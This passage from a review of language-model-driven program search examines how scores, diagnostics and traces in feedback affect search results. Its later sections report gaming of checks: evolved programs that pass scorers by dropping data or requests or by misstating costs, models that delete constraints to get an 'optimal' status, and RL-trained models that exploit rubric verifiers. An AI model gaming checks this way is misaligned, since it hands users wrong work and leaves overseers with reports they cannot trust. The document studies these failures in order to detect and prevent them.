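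The prompt experiment added only numbers, which makes it easier to interpret. The search with sub-scores needed about a sixth of the trials but finished less than four points ahead, so the effect was larger on speed than on final quality. But the system also uses sub-scores for selection, so the search may have been faster because the proposer revised its prompts better or because it had more varied parents to work from. A third version that used the sub-scores for selection but hid them from the proposer would separate the two effects.

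Agrawal and colleagues do not report the number of runs or the spread between runs for any of these tests. The differences are all in the same direction, so the overall pattern is less likely to be due to chance, but the size of each difference is uncertain.

### Feedback in the search for mimetic operators

De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models*, repeated every version of their search for mimetic operators ten times. To solve a differential equation, a computer replaces derivatives with arithmetic on a grid of points. A mimetic operator is a matrix that does this while exactly preserving certain properties of the original equation, such as conservation. It must satisfy many conditions at once. For instance, an operator can be accurate near the boundary and still violate an energy identity.

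The language model writes a short specification that sets the intended accuracy, the treatment of the boundary, the number of grid points each row of the matrix may use, and the quantity to optimise. A compiler turns the specification into a linear program, and a solver, not the language model, looks for the numbers in the matrix. If the solver finds them, a separate verifier tests the exact identities, the operator's eigenvalues (which show whether it produces spurious oscillations) and the errors on two test equations. Every version of the search used the same thresholds.

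Four versions used language models and differed in what the prompt included about earlier attempts. One had no archive, another showed only the structure of earlier attempts, and a third showed their full metrics. The fourth used an "illumination" archive, which keeps good programs of many different kinds. These four versions each made 12 solver calls per run, over ten runs. Three versions without a language model made 24 calls per run: a random search, a statistical model that predicted which specifications would work, and a sampler that followed an expert's knowledge of the field.

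| Version | Valid operators | Share | Valid operators per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, full metrics | 66 of 120 | 55.0% | 85.1 |
| Language model, illumination archive | 64 of 120 | 53.3% | 80.2 |
| Expert's knowledge | 120 of 240 | 50.0% | – |
| Language model, structure only | 32 of 120 | 26.7% | 45.7 |
| Statistical model | 57 of 240 | 23.8% | – |
| Language model, no archive | 20 of 120 | 16.7% | 37.9 |
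| Random | 32 of 240 | 13.3% | – |

Without metrics, the language models did not reliably beat random search. The p-value, corrected for multiple comparisons, was 0.41 with no archive and 0.33 with structure only, compared with 0.012 with either full metrics or the illumination archive. Adding metrics to the structure of earlier programs raised the number of valid operators from 32 to 66 and brought the language models level with the expert's knowledge.

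This is strong evidence that results help, but it doesn't quite answer whether diagnostics beat a score. None of the four versions attached a single score to each earlier program, so one good score might have helped as much as the separate metrics did. Three language models (GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner) shared the proposals, and de Curtò and de Zarzà scheduled the models and their roles separately for each version, so one version may have benefited from a better mix of models. They therefore call the comparison "not fully causal".

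### When a diagnosis was no better than a fresh attempt

The same study also tested diagnosis more directly. After randomly chosen failed proposals, the system offered the proposer a diagnosis and the chance to refine its work. Of 42 refined proposals, 20 (48%) were valid, compared with 25 of 55 fresh ones (45%).

The samples are too small to rule out a useful effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 18 percentage points in favour of fresh proposals to 22 points in favour of refined ones. Still, the result shows that one-step repairs are unlikely to explain why the full-metrics version produced twice as many valid operators as the structure-only version.

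The failures suggest why the diagnosis helped so little. Over the whole study, de Curtò and de Zarzà identified the group of constraints responsible for each of 638 infeasible specifications. In 637 of them, it was the same group, a set of equations that act as the grid's version of integration by parts and tie one operator to another across the entire grid. Because the diagnosis was nearly always the same, it gave the proposer almost no information about what was wrong with a particular specification. The proposer also cannot fix the problem by changing one number, as it can in the factory model. It has to find a compatible combination of accuracy, boundary treatment and row widths.

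Full metrics on earlier attempts can help with that because they let the proposer compare combinations that worked with ones that didn't. This would explain why feedback helped so much overall when a diagnosis of the latest failure did not, but the study didn't test this explanation.

The share of valid operators is also a poor guide to which version finds the best one. De Curtò and de Zarzà took the best program from each language-model version and reconstructed its operator in exact arithmetic. On a test equation, the operator from the structure-only version had an error of 0.9 ten-millionths. The errors of the others were 1.3 with full metrics, 2.7 with no archive and 51 with the illumination archive. So a version that didn't reliably beat random search on validity produced the strongest operator. (An established operator is still about 69 times more accurate on this equation, but it lacks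 the exact properties that the study was looking for.)

Each version has only one winner, so this ranking could easily change if the study were repeated. GLM-5.2 wrote the best operator and MiniMax-M3 wrote the other three, so the model may have mattered more than the feedback. De Curtò and de Zarzà conclude that richer feedback produces valid proposals more reliably, but that a search with less information can still produce an exceptional one. A higher rate of valid programs matters less to a user who needs only one excellent program and can discard the failures.

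In a later follow-up, 98.6% of the specifications were in the right format but only 59.1% were distinct, which suggests that repetition also limits what a search can learn from its archive. De Curtò and de Zarzà therefore treat the follow-up's results on feedback as exploratory, and recommend that future searches force the proposer to try something different after it repeats itself.

### Cloud scheduling and the overfitting explanation

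More detailed feedback can also lead to worse results than less detailed feedback. Cheng and colleagues tested three levels of feedback on a scheduling problem called Can't Be Late, in which a program has to finish a computing job by a deadline at the lowest cost. The program can use spot machines, which are cheap but which the cloud provider may withdraw at any time, or on-demand machines, which are reliable but cost more. The checker runs the program on many recorded patterns of spot availability.

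The search reduced the total cost by 7.7% when that cost was the only feedback. The reduction was 13.0% when the proposer also saw the five scenarios on which its program did worst, and 10.2% when it saw a full breakdown of every scenario on several measures. The final cost was about 6% higher with the bare score than with the five worst scenarios, and about 3% higher with the full breakdown than with the five worst scenarios.

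Cheng and colleagues conclude that too much detail can lead to overfitting, where a program fits the scenarios used in the search but does worse on new ones. This could be tested by comparing each program's savings on both sets of scenarios. If the full breakdown caused overfitting, its program should do at least as well as the others on the search scenarios and fall behind only on the new ones. Cheng and colleagues give a single figure for each level of feedback, so readers can't make this comparison.

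In another experiment that bears indirectly on the question, they evolved programs for the same task on 3% of the training scenarios and on all of them. If the programs overfit easily, those trained on 3% should do much worse. The main text states that training on a narrow set of scenarios hurt performance on new ones, but the appendix it cites describes similarly shaped savings curves in both cases and the same ranking of the three methods. This is weak evidence that overfitting is a serious problem on this task.

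Overfitting also doesn't explain why showing the proposer the five worst scenarios worked better than showing it all of them. A short list should make overfitting more likely, since the proposer can tailor its program to the five cases it sees, as happened when Yang and Shi's search rewrote the seed each time. A simpler explanation is that changes are most likely to help in the worst scenarios, and with a full breakdown the proposer has to find those among many entries that need no repair.

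The 3% difference between the two detailed reports could also be due to chance. In their main experiments, Cheng and colleagues ran each system three times on this task, and the spread between runs was 0.5% of the average cost for GEPA with Gemini 3 and 3.7% for OpenEvolve with GPT-5. A 3% difference would therefore be convincing for the first combination but not for the second. In describing the ablation, they don't state which system they used or how many times they ran it. The advantage of showing the five worst scenarios over giving only the bare score is about twice as large, so it is a little less likely to be due to chance.

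Cheng and colleagues also credit feedback on individual results for GEPA's success on four problems where the checker produces several results. GEPA had the best average on all four with GPT-5 as the proposer, but with Gemini 3, OpenEvolve beat it on two and tied with it on a third. The systems also differ in how they choose parents and how many evaluations they use for each proposal, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback.

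### Summaries and full traces

In one experiment, a summary of a long report led to worse results than no report at all. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) evolves harnesses, the Python code that builds a language model's prompts, calls the model and reads its answers. The proposer is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can open files from earlier attempts, including traces that record the input and output of every model call.

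On a text-classification task, the best accuracy during the search was 41.0% when the proposer received only scores, 34.9% with scores and a written summary, and 57.0% with the full traces. Mukherjee and Tanjim think the summaries obscured which of several calls had caused a failure. With the traces, the proposer could find the faulty call and change only that one. Yang and Shi's summaries also did worse when they left out the right answers.

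The experiment covers only one task with 50 search examples, so the six-point loss from summaries amounts to about three examples. It measures the best accuracy during the search, on examples whose traces the proposer could study, rather than on new examples.

A broader comparison in the same paper produced very different results. Mukherjee and Tanjim ran the search on ten tasks, with either full traces or only a single reward that combined accuracy, safety and token use. They then tested the resulting harnesses on new examples with 12 language models.

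| Feedback | Accuracy on seven ability tasks | Score on three safety tasks | Average of all ten | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces and separate scores | 0.539 | 0.781 | 0.611 | 572 |
| Single reward | 0.539 | 0.754 | 0.604 | 640 |

The 16-point advantage on one task has shrunk to an average of less than one point, and there is no advantage on the ability tasks. Text classification may be unusually well suited to traces, or the traces may have helped mostly on the examples used in the search. The remaining difference is in safety and token use, two of the three goals that the single reward combined. A safe harness in these tests had to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. The combined reward didn't show the proposer whether a change had affected accuracy, safety or token use.

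Extra guidance in the prompt had similarly mixed effects. Mukherjee and Tanjim normally gave the proposer files of advice for each task. When they removed the files, the combined score fell by 6% on a task about database queries but rose by 20% on one of the safety tasks. On the safety task, the search had settled on a strategy described in the advice file, and it found a better one when the file was removed.

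### Smaller ablations

Two other groups removed written feedback from their systems and measured the loss.

| Study | Task | With written feedback | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villuri and colleagues | Maze navigation, out of 30 | 25.8 | 18.6 |
| Villuri and colleagues | Circle packing, relative to a reference solution | 0.952 | 0.657 |
| Villuri and colleagues | Function minimisation | 1.511 | 1.330 |
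| Villuri and colleagues | Hospital and power-grid planning | 0.654 | 0.582 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Drawing charts, out of 100 | 59.85 | 54.30 |

*Dynamic Adaptation of the LLM Context for Generating Routines with Coupled Semantics* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a system in which one language model writes programs and another reads the execution logs and reports what went wrong. These reports can be as specific as a per-constraint report, such as naming two circles that overlap, but they also suggest what to do next. The ablation therefore measures the combined value of diagnosis and advice. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli ran every version ten times with 300 evaluations per run, and all four losses were statistically significant.

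How the full system compared with OpenEvolve depended on when the search stopped. It led on seven of eight problems after both 300 and 600 evaluations, but trailed on seven of the eight after 1,000. On circle packing, it led by 0.952 to 0.903 after 300 evaluations and trailed by 0.961 to 0.978 after 1,000. Villuri and colleagues attribute the reversal to population size, because their system develops one program at a time while OpenEvolve keeps many. The reversal is therefore not evidence that diagnostics lose their value in a long search, but a test with only 300 evaluations can make a system look better than it would at a larger budget.

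*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge each program against a list of requirements and comment on its faults. Its ablation removes the comments but keeps the score. Compared with a single attempt without search, which scored 46.20, search with scores alone achieved about 60% of the total improvement, and the comments added the rest. Because the same judge also gives the final score, the proposer may have learned from the comments what this particular judge rewards. This is less of a risk when ordinary code measures the violations.

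Lin and colleagues' ablation, in which separate metrics alone improved document search on three datasets, points in the same direction.

### Fresh attempts as a control

Repeated attempts tend to improve a model's best result, even if the feedback has no effect. An experiment should therefore include a control in which the model starts from scratch each time and the checker keeps the best attempt.

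In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023), Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. An exact checker replied with pass or fail, the first error, or all the errors. The content of the reply made little difference. Most of the improvement came from the number of attempts, because a correct colouring often turned up among several answers and the checker could identify it.

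In the later experiments, newer models edit long programs over many rounds, and most of the ablations found that the content of the feedback message affects their results. But the mimetic-operator study, which compared refined proposals with fresh ones, again found almost no difference. Most of the other ablations compare two kinds of feedback without including fresh proposals, so they can't show whether refining works better than starting fresh.

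Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran this control on a large scale in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They compared 600 recorded runs of three systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks with 8,000 programs per task that the model wrote independently, from the task description alone. After matching the two sides on tokens and removing programs that exploited faults in the checker, they found that evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task.

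The other three combinations were all on the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks for an arrangement of points that makes the smallest triangle they form as large as possible. Evolution led by 23% to 28% on this problem. Oved and colleagues explain that a good program for it can be improved many times in succession, while on the other four tasks a fresh program is almost as good as an improved one. When they repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the two mathematical tasks, they again found a large lead on the Heilbronn problem and a small one on circle packing. Results with a third model showed that the size of the lead also depends on the model.

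The comparison with fresh sampling puts an upper limit on how much feedback contributed in these systems. If earlier programs, scores and messages together improved the result by 5%, replacing one kind of message with another probably wouldn't have changed it much. Better diagnostics than these systems provided could still have helped more. The comparison doesn't test scores against diagnostics, because the evolving systems differed from fresh sampling in everything they added to the prompt.

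The results on circle packing also suggest that diagnostics matter most when there are few evaluations. With budgets of tens of millions of tokens, fresh programs came within 4% of the evolved ones. Agrawal and colleagues' score-only search, which had a far smaller budget, ended 6% short of the best packing. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the large losses Villuri and colleagues found at 300 evaluations.

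### Counting tokens as well as attempts

Most of the ablations give both versions the same number of attempts. This favours the version with diagnostics, because its longer prompts make each attempt cost more. The same money would have bought more attempts with the score-only version.

Oved and colleagues measured an average of about 23,000 tokens per proposal in OpenEvolve, 27,000 in EvoX and 34,000 in AdaEvolve, compared with between 4,100 and 6,000 for a fresh attempt. The evolving systems include the current program and part of the archive in every prompt, and both grow during the search. With equal numbers of proposals, evolution therefore had almost six times the token budget of fresh sampling. Matching the number of language model calls doesn't equalize the budgets either, because one proposal takes between 1.3 and 1.8 calls on average and the calls differ in length.

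Correcting for this changed the results less than the difference in budget might suggest. The average lead of evolution over fresh sampling fell from 9% to 7%. In one case, OpenEvolve's 2% lead on a task about sending data between clouds became a 1% deficit. Fresh sampling gained little from its extra attempts because it had almost stopped improving. The last doubling of samples raised the best score by less than 0.5% on three tasks, 1.4% on the Heilbronn problem and 3.6% on the cloud task.

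Long diagnostics can add as many tokens as old programs do. At 15 tokens per entry, the complete 429-entry report on 26 circles would take about 6,400 tokens, more than Oved and colleagues measured for an entire fresh attempt. A report listing only the worst few violations would take fewer than 100.

The main result of the mimetic-operator study still holds when measured per token, including tokens spent on malformed and duplicate proposals. The full-metrics version produced 3.3 times as many valid operators per call as the version with no archive. It used about 47% more tokens, so it produced 2.2 times as many per token. Its advantage over the structure-only version falls only from 2.1 times per call to 1.9 times per token.

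In Agrawal and colleagues' prompt experiment, the search with separate scores would still have the advantage if each trial used up to six times as many tokens, and a handful of extra numbers is unlikely to add that many. In their circle-packing comparison with OpenEvolve, their system spent $3.18 on 63 evaluations, or about 5 cents each, while OpenEvolve spent about 2 cents each on its 100 evaluations. The higher cost per evaluation was worth it, because OpenEvolve was still slightly behind after 200 evaluations and $6.85. However, the systems differ in much more than their feedback messages, so diagnostics may explain only part of the difference in results.

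The other studies don't provide enough information for such a correction. Villuri and colleagues count evaluations, which leaves out the work of the second language model that writes the diagnoses. Mukherjee and Tanjim report that the search with full traces used 9.2 million tokens to evaluate harnesses and the search with a single reward used 10.4 million. They leave the proposer's own reading out of these totals and call it negligible, but the proposer opened a median of 82 files in each round, and reading traces is the extra work that separates the two versions.

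Token counts also leave out the computing time needed to produce a diagnosis. In *CoEvoP&R* (Chen, Karri and Xiao, 2026), a language model evolves formulas that guide the placement of components on a chip. Placement is fast enough to run for every valid formula, but the most faithful feedback comes from routing all the wires, which takes far longer, so the system routes only selected candidates. A fair comparison between a search that used the router's reports and one that used only a quick placement score would have to give the second search extra attempts for the computing time it saved as well as for its shorter prompts.

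## Programs that pass the reported checks but miss the problem

A program can pass every reported check and still be useless, because the checker tests only the requirements someone wrote into it. Detailed feedback helps the proposer pass those checks sooner, which is an advantage if they cover the whole problem but may also lead the proposer to a wrong answer sooner if they leave something out.

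### Why unchecked requirements get dropped

Let C be the requirements of the real problem and K the subset that the checker tests and reports. Let F(C) be the set of plans that satisfy all of C, and F(K) the set that satisfy K. Every plan in F(C) is also in F(K), so for a cost f,

lowest f in F(K) ≤ lowest f in F(C).

If the two sides are equal, a search can reach the lowest cost without breaking any requirement. If the left side is lower, every plan with the lowest cost breaks a requirement outside K. A stronger search is then more likely to end at a wrong plan, because a weaker one may never find the lower cost.

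Both cases can occur in the factory problem. If the checker leaves out the ceiling of 100, the cheapest plan that meets the three minimums is still (60, 40, 0), which is within the ceiling. But if the checker leaves out the second minimum, the cheapest plan without negative output is (60, 0, 0), which lowers the cost from 100 to 60 but makes none of the second product. Omitted requirements are most at risk of being violated when meeting them raises the cost.

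The same thing can happen when the proposer writes a model for a solver and the only reported check is the solver's status. In the miswritten model, the second minimum is 50 and no plan is feasible. ORLoopBench permits dropping a constraint as a repair. Dropping the second minimum clears the conflict, and because Gurobi gives every variable a lower bound of 0, the solver returns (60, 0, 0) with the status "optimal". Dropping the first minimum instead also clears the conflict and gives (0, 50, 0) at a cost of 50. The intended repair costs 100, so a search that ranked solvable models by cost would rank it behind both deletions.

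Smaller changes can be wrong in the same way. The model is solvable for any second minimum m between 0 and 40, at a cost of 60 + m, so each unit the proposer cuts from the customer's order lowers the cost by 1. ORLoopBench's test of the optimal value would catch both deletions, but it has a 5% tolerance. A minimum of 36, with a cost of 96, would therefore count as a full recovery even though the customer gets 4 units too few.

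Ao and colleagues contrast solver feedback with unit tests, which only sample a program's behaviour, whereas a solver certifies its result. This is true, but the certificate applies only to the model as written. The plan (60, 0, 0) is optimal for the model without the second minimum, but it still fails the second customer. A program can therefore pass tests that cover too few inputs, or get a good status from a solver when its model lacks a requirement, and still not solve the problem.

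### What naming the checks could add

An IIS makes both right and wrong repairs easier to find. Suppose a model has 1,000 constraints and a single IIS containing four of them. If the prompt reports only that the model is infeasible, a proposer that deletes one constraint at random has a 1 in 250 chance of clearing the conflict. If the prompt includes the IIS, the proposer can clear the conflict by deleting any of the four. The IIS also narrows the search for the typing error from 1,000 constraints to four, so it isn't obvious whether it helps wrong repairs more than right ones.

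A full report can also show which requirements the checker doesn't test. If the problem description lists four requirements and every report covers the same three, the proposer can infer that the fourth won't affect the score. With only a score, it would have to break each requirement in turn and see whether the score fell, which takes about one evaluation per requirement.

This difference probably matters most in short searches. Over thousands of evaluations, selection can favor programs that exploit the gap in the checks, even if the proposer never infers that the gap exists. A program that happens to skip unchecked work scores higher, becomes a parent and passes the omission to its descendants.

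### Solvable models of the wrong problem

In one of ORLoopBench's tests, language models regenerated all the code for an optimisation model with integer variables instead of editing one constraint at a time. Ao and colleagues compared how often the solver returned "optimal" with how often the optimal value also matched the intended one within the tolerance.

The paper's main text gives these rates for GPT-5.4 as 90% and 28.2%. The 28.2% is a five-step recovery rate, which the benchmark defines as a share of all problems, although the text could be read as saying that 28.2% of the solvable models were right. The share of solvable models with the right value is therefore 28.2/90, or about 31%. The table gives the same calculation for the other language models, with their recovery rates from the main test on integer models for comparison.

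| Language model | Solvable after regeneration | Right value after regeneration | Right value as a share of solvable | Right value when editing constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 28.2% | 31% | 66.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 22.4% | 26% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 17.8% | 22% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 0.8% | 27% | 64.7% |

For the first three, more than 60% of all attempts ended in a solvable model with the wrong optimal value. If the "solvable" column allows more than five steps, some of those attempts may have reached the right value later. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, almost never produced a solvable model this way.

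The true share of correct models could be even lower, because a wrong model can have the right optimal value. For example, cutting the first minimum in the factory model to 50 makes the model wrong but doesn't change its optimal value.

Ao and colleagues explain that a regenerated model may change the costs, the meaning of the variables, or the links between constraints. They conclude that editing single constraints avoids this problem because it leaves the objective unchanged. The last column supports a weaker claim. The same language models recovered the right value two to four times as often when they edited constraints (and far more often in Gemini's case), but after five steps they still hadn't recovered it on about 30% or more of the problems. An edit that leaves the objective unchanged can also violate a requirement. For example, dropping the factory's second minimum changes one constraint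 and no costs, but the resulting plan is still wrong.

Some of ORLoopBench's errors test for this directly. In the "optimal selection" type, several repairs make the optimization model solvable, but only one preserves the original optimal value. In Ao and colleagues' example, loosening one constraint by 10% lowers the value by 5%, loosening another by 5% lowers it by 15%, and rewriting a third leaves it unchanged. A rule to make the smallest change would pick the repair that lowers the value most. On average, the 26 language models in the main comparison recovered 76% of these problems within five steps.

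A wrong repair does less harm if the loop continues after it. In one recorded attempt at the factory problem, a version of Qwen3-8B without the reinforcement learning raised the ceiling, which changed the status but worsened the objective. It then rewrote the second minimum and solved the problem on its fifth step. If the loop had stopped at the first solvable model, the higher ceiling might have remained.

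### Supply-chain repairs that fail operational checks

OptiRepair tests repaired models more thoroughly. Once a supply-chain model is solvable, Ao and colleagues apply up to five checks from inventory theory to the plan it produces. The table describes each check and shows how many of the benchmark's ten error types it applies to.

| Check | A plan fails if | Error types |
|---|---|---|
| Stable stock | At some stage, the standard deviation of stock over time is more than twice the average | 6 |
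| Limited amplification | At some stage behind the retailer, the variance of orders is more than three times that of customer demand | 0 |
| Stock location | The retailer's average stock exceeds a quarter of average demand while the stages behind it hold almost nothing | 6 |
| Cost consistency | Storage costs rise from the retailer towards the factory, or the costs in the model differ from the specification | 9 |
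| Smooth orders | The largest jump between one period's order and the next is at least five times the average order | 1 |

Ao and colleagues skip a check on any error type where the way they inserted the error would make even a correct repair fail that check. As a result, they never use the amplification check, and each plan goes through at most three checks. Plans for four of the error types go through only one.

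These gaps make a pass weaker evidence that a repair is sound. The paper's introduction describes the danger of a repair that loosens a capacity limit so far that one stage orders ten times what it can physically handle. The three checks for capacity errors measure stock and costs, not order size, so such a plan could pass. The operational checks are also an incomplete K, although a larger one than the solver's status.

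The paper reports that roughly one in four feasible repairs failed the checks, based on an average pass rate of 76.3% across 22 off-the-shelf language models. But three of the models (Qwen2.5-32B, Kimi K2 and Llama-3.3-70B) passed only 3% to 18% of the time because their answers in this phase were in the wrong format. The other 19 averaged 86.7%, so about one in eight of their repairs failed.

That average weights all 19 models equally, even though some made four times as many repairs as others. All faced the same 284 problems, so we can pool their repairs by dividing the sum of their combined success rates by the sum of their feasibility rates. The pooled pass rate is about 83%, so about one repair in six failed.

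Even this figure may be too favourable, because the weaker LLMs mostly repaired easy problems. These include the 30 that were solvable from the start, where the cost check identifies the wrong cost. Qwen2.5-14B passed 97% of the time, but it had only about 37 feasible models, and up to 30 of them could have come from these cost problems. GPT-5.2 passed on 120 of about 152 feasible models. It solved all 30 cost problems, so it passed on 90 of the other 122 or so, or about 74%.

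A test in which Ao and colleagues used different models for the two phases also supports this. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the second phase on 90.5% of its own repairs. When it took over from a trained model that had made 97.2% of the problems solvable, it passed on 71% of those, or 69.4% of all problems. GPT-5.2 also passed on 71% when it took over from the trained model. The problems Claude Opus couldn't repair itself were apparently harder to repair correctly, though the trained model's repairs may also have been worse. One in four is therefore a reasonable estimate for strong models on hard problems, but not for the reason the paper's average suggests.

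All these failures remained after the models had received feedback. When a plan failed a check, the language model was told which property the plan violated and had up to three more tries. In one example, an expensive retailer held more stock than a cheaper warehouse, and the model corrected the cost that had caused this after being told of the problem. The initial failure rate must have been at least as high as the final one.

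### Scorers that accept unfinished work

In searches that optimise running time or cost, the easiest way to improve the score is often to do less of the work. Cheng and colleagues found several programs that did this. One program, meant to copy data cheaply to several cloud regions, cut the cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data. Another, meant to spread the parts of a language model evenly across graphics processors, achieved a good balance by giving zero weight to 97% of them. On a third task, some programs skipped a stage of the evaluation.

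Cheng and colleagues observed more of these exploits, and subtler ones, when the proposer could rewrite a whole file than when it could edit only marked sections. One whole-file rewrite removed a memory limit that a restricted edit couldn't have touched. This fits the ORLoopBench result, where regenerating a whole model led to more wrong answers than editing one constraint.

Oved and colleagues counted such exploits in their comparison of evolution with fresh sampling. They reran the best programs from up to 120 runs per task to check directly whether each had done the job, except on the model-serving task, where the logs already contained this information.

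| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Sending data between clouds | A plan that delivered no data | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data between clouds | A plan that misstated its own price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving language models | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
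| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The two mathematical tasks had no exploits because their checkers validate the finished object, for instance by rejecting any arrangement with a point outside the triangle. The language model and the search methods were the same on all five tasks, so the number of exploits depended a lot on the checker.

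The exploit rate for transaction scheduling was only 2.5% of runs, but users usually run a search several times and keep the best result, which makes them more likely to end up with an exploit. If each run independently has a 2.5% chance of ending in an exploit that outscores every valid program, the best of 40 runs is an exploit about 64% of the time. For AdaEvolve, the schedule with three transactions made evolution look five times as good as fresh sampling, but the lead was 2% after the audit.

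Selection also spreads an exploit within a run. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score. Once such a program is in the store, the search uses it as a parent and loses the valid programs it might have improved.

The misstated price is a harder case because the data did arrive. The simulator calculated the cost from information in the submitted plan instead of from the original network, so a plan that passed the delivery check could still be priced at a fraction of its true cost. Rerunning the program gave the same false price. Oved and colleagues found the problem only by comparing the network in the plan with the real one. Adding the missing delivery requirement to K would have stopped only one of the two exploits on this task.

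### Exploitation without a detailed message

None of these exploits requires a message that names the checks. A schedule with three transactions finishes sooner than one with 300, so it gets a better score whatever else the proposer reads. Experiments that train language models give cleaner evidence, because the model may receive only a number as feedback.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts that a good answer should include. A second language model, the verifier, judged whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The model in training saw the question but not the rubric, so its feedback amounted to a single score.

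The model still learned to exploit the criteria. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger models rejudge the criteria that the verifier had newly credited. With a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. In about a third of the wrong credits, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.

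These are errors in judging the criteria in K. A stronger verifier reduces them, and exact code can often prevent them. But Mahmoud and colleagues found a separate problem with requirements outside K. Even with the stronger verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who didn't use it preferred those from before training. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria that reward mentioning something, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. More accurate grading couldn't solve this problem because the rubric gave credit for including the right points but did too little to penalise the wrong ones.

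*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the model does see the checks. It uses IFBench, a benchmark that adds constraints to an ordinary request, such as requiring the answer to contain exactly five numbers. Code tests whether the response meets the constraints, but not whether it answers the request.

Language-model judges rated DeepSeek V4 Pro's response to one request 9.33 out of 10. When the five-number rule was added, the model returned little more than the digits 0 to 4. This passed the benchmark's check, but the judges rated it 2.00. All the frontier models that Yoon and colleagues compared answered the plain requests well, but when constraints were added, the models that met more of them tended to write worse answers.

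Training on the same checks widened the gap between meeting the constraints and answering well. Averaged over five small models, the share of constraints met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. On requests where a model failed the constraints before training and passed them afterwards, quality dropped by an average of 2.05 points.

The comparison between plain and constrained requests comes close to testing the effect of naming a constraint, because only the stated checks change. But the added rule also makes the task harder, so some loss of quality would be reasonable even from a model that was trying to satisfy both the request and the rule. Yoon and colleagues also didn't compare naming a constraint with giving only a score for it.

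### Whether more detail makes it worse

There is strong evidence that language models and searches exploit incomplete checks in optimisation models, systems code and model training, including in cases where the only feedback was a number. Testing whether more detailed messages increase exploitation requires different evidence, from an experiment that changes only the message.

In such an experiment, both groups would have the same proposer, reported checks, selection rule and budget. An acceptance check would cover requirements that neither message mentions. The experiment would compare the share of programs that fail the acceptance check among those that pass the reported ones, because the raw number of failures could be misleading. Suppose 20 of 100 runs with a bare score pass the reported checks and five of those are wrong, while 60 of 100 runs with a detailed report pass and 15 are wrong.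 The detailed report has led to three times as many wrong programs, but also to three times as many right ones, and 25% of the passing programs are wrong in both groups.

Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Oved and colleagues compared exploits under different feedback messages, so their counts of loose scorers don't show whether the message affects exploits. The cloud-scheduling ablation varied the level of detail in the feedback, but it measured savings, not exploits.

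Yang and Shi's experiment comes closer, since they kept the selection rule fixed, varied the message and tested the programs on held-out cases. The proposer that kept rewriting the seed neglected the duration formats missing from its list, a mild form of the feared effect. This harm disappeared once the list changed during the search, so it came from showing the same few failures every time rather than from detail itself. Breaking an unreported case also gave the programs no advantage, so the experiment measures neglect and provides little evidence about deliberate shortcuts.

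If detailed reports led to overfitting, the gap between scores on the search data and on held-out data should grow. In the document-search ablation by Lin and colleagues, the gap was 0.058 with the original feedback, 0.066 with separate metrics, and 0.051 with separate metrics and edit records. Held-out scores rose with each addition. With three runs per dataset, the changes in the gap are too small to mean much, but they give no sign that the extra detail mainly helped the programs fit the search queries.

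Sarkar's experiment with conflicting logic rules found a large difference in the opposite direction. When a problem has no solution, any edit that makes the program solvable is a feasible-but-wrong repair, and the weaker language model made far fewer of these when it received the conflict set. The added instruction to leave a correct program unchanged may explain part of the difference. But that instruction would have been harder to follow without the conflict set, because the model would have had to compare every rule with the problem description instead of a few. The conflict set gave the model a way to find out that the problem had no solution, while with the bare message it could do little except keep editing until the solver returned an answer.

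## Grading programs on more than the diagnostics report

A search can send the proposer detailed diagnostics to guide each revision and still use a different test to accept or reject the final program. The search runs this test on the finished program, or on a few finalists, and keeps the results out of the prompts. De Curtò and de Zarzà, for example, accepted or rejected each mimetic operator using a fixed verifier that the language models couldn't influence.

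The problem description should still state every requirement, because a program can meet an unstated one only by luck. The search should withhold only the acceptance check's test cases and results.

### Why the search log is not enough

The log of a search can't show which of the accepted programs are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for language models that train on rewards from an automatic verifier. A verifier that accepts a given set of answers gives the same rewards whether all of them are correct or some are wrong, so training runs identically and leaves the same log. No analysis can tell the two cases apart, however long the log is. In the factory problem, a checker without the second minimum accepts (60, 0, 0), and its log is the same whether the second customer ordered 40 units or none.

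The same argument applies to a search with a fixed checker. The argument assumes that the log contains no other information about correctness. Someone who compares an accepted program with the problem description uses outside information and may well find the error.

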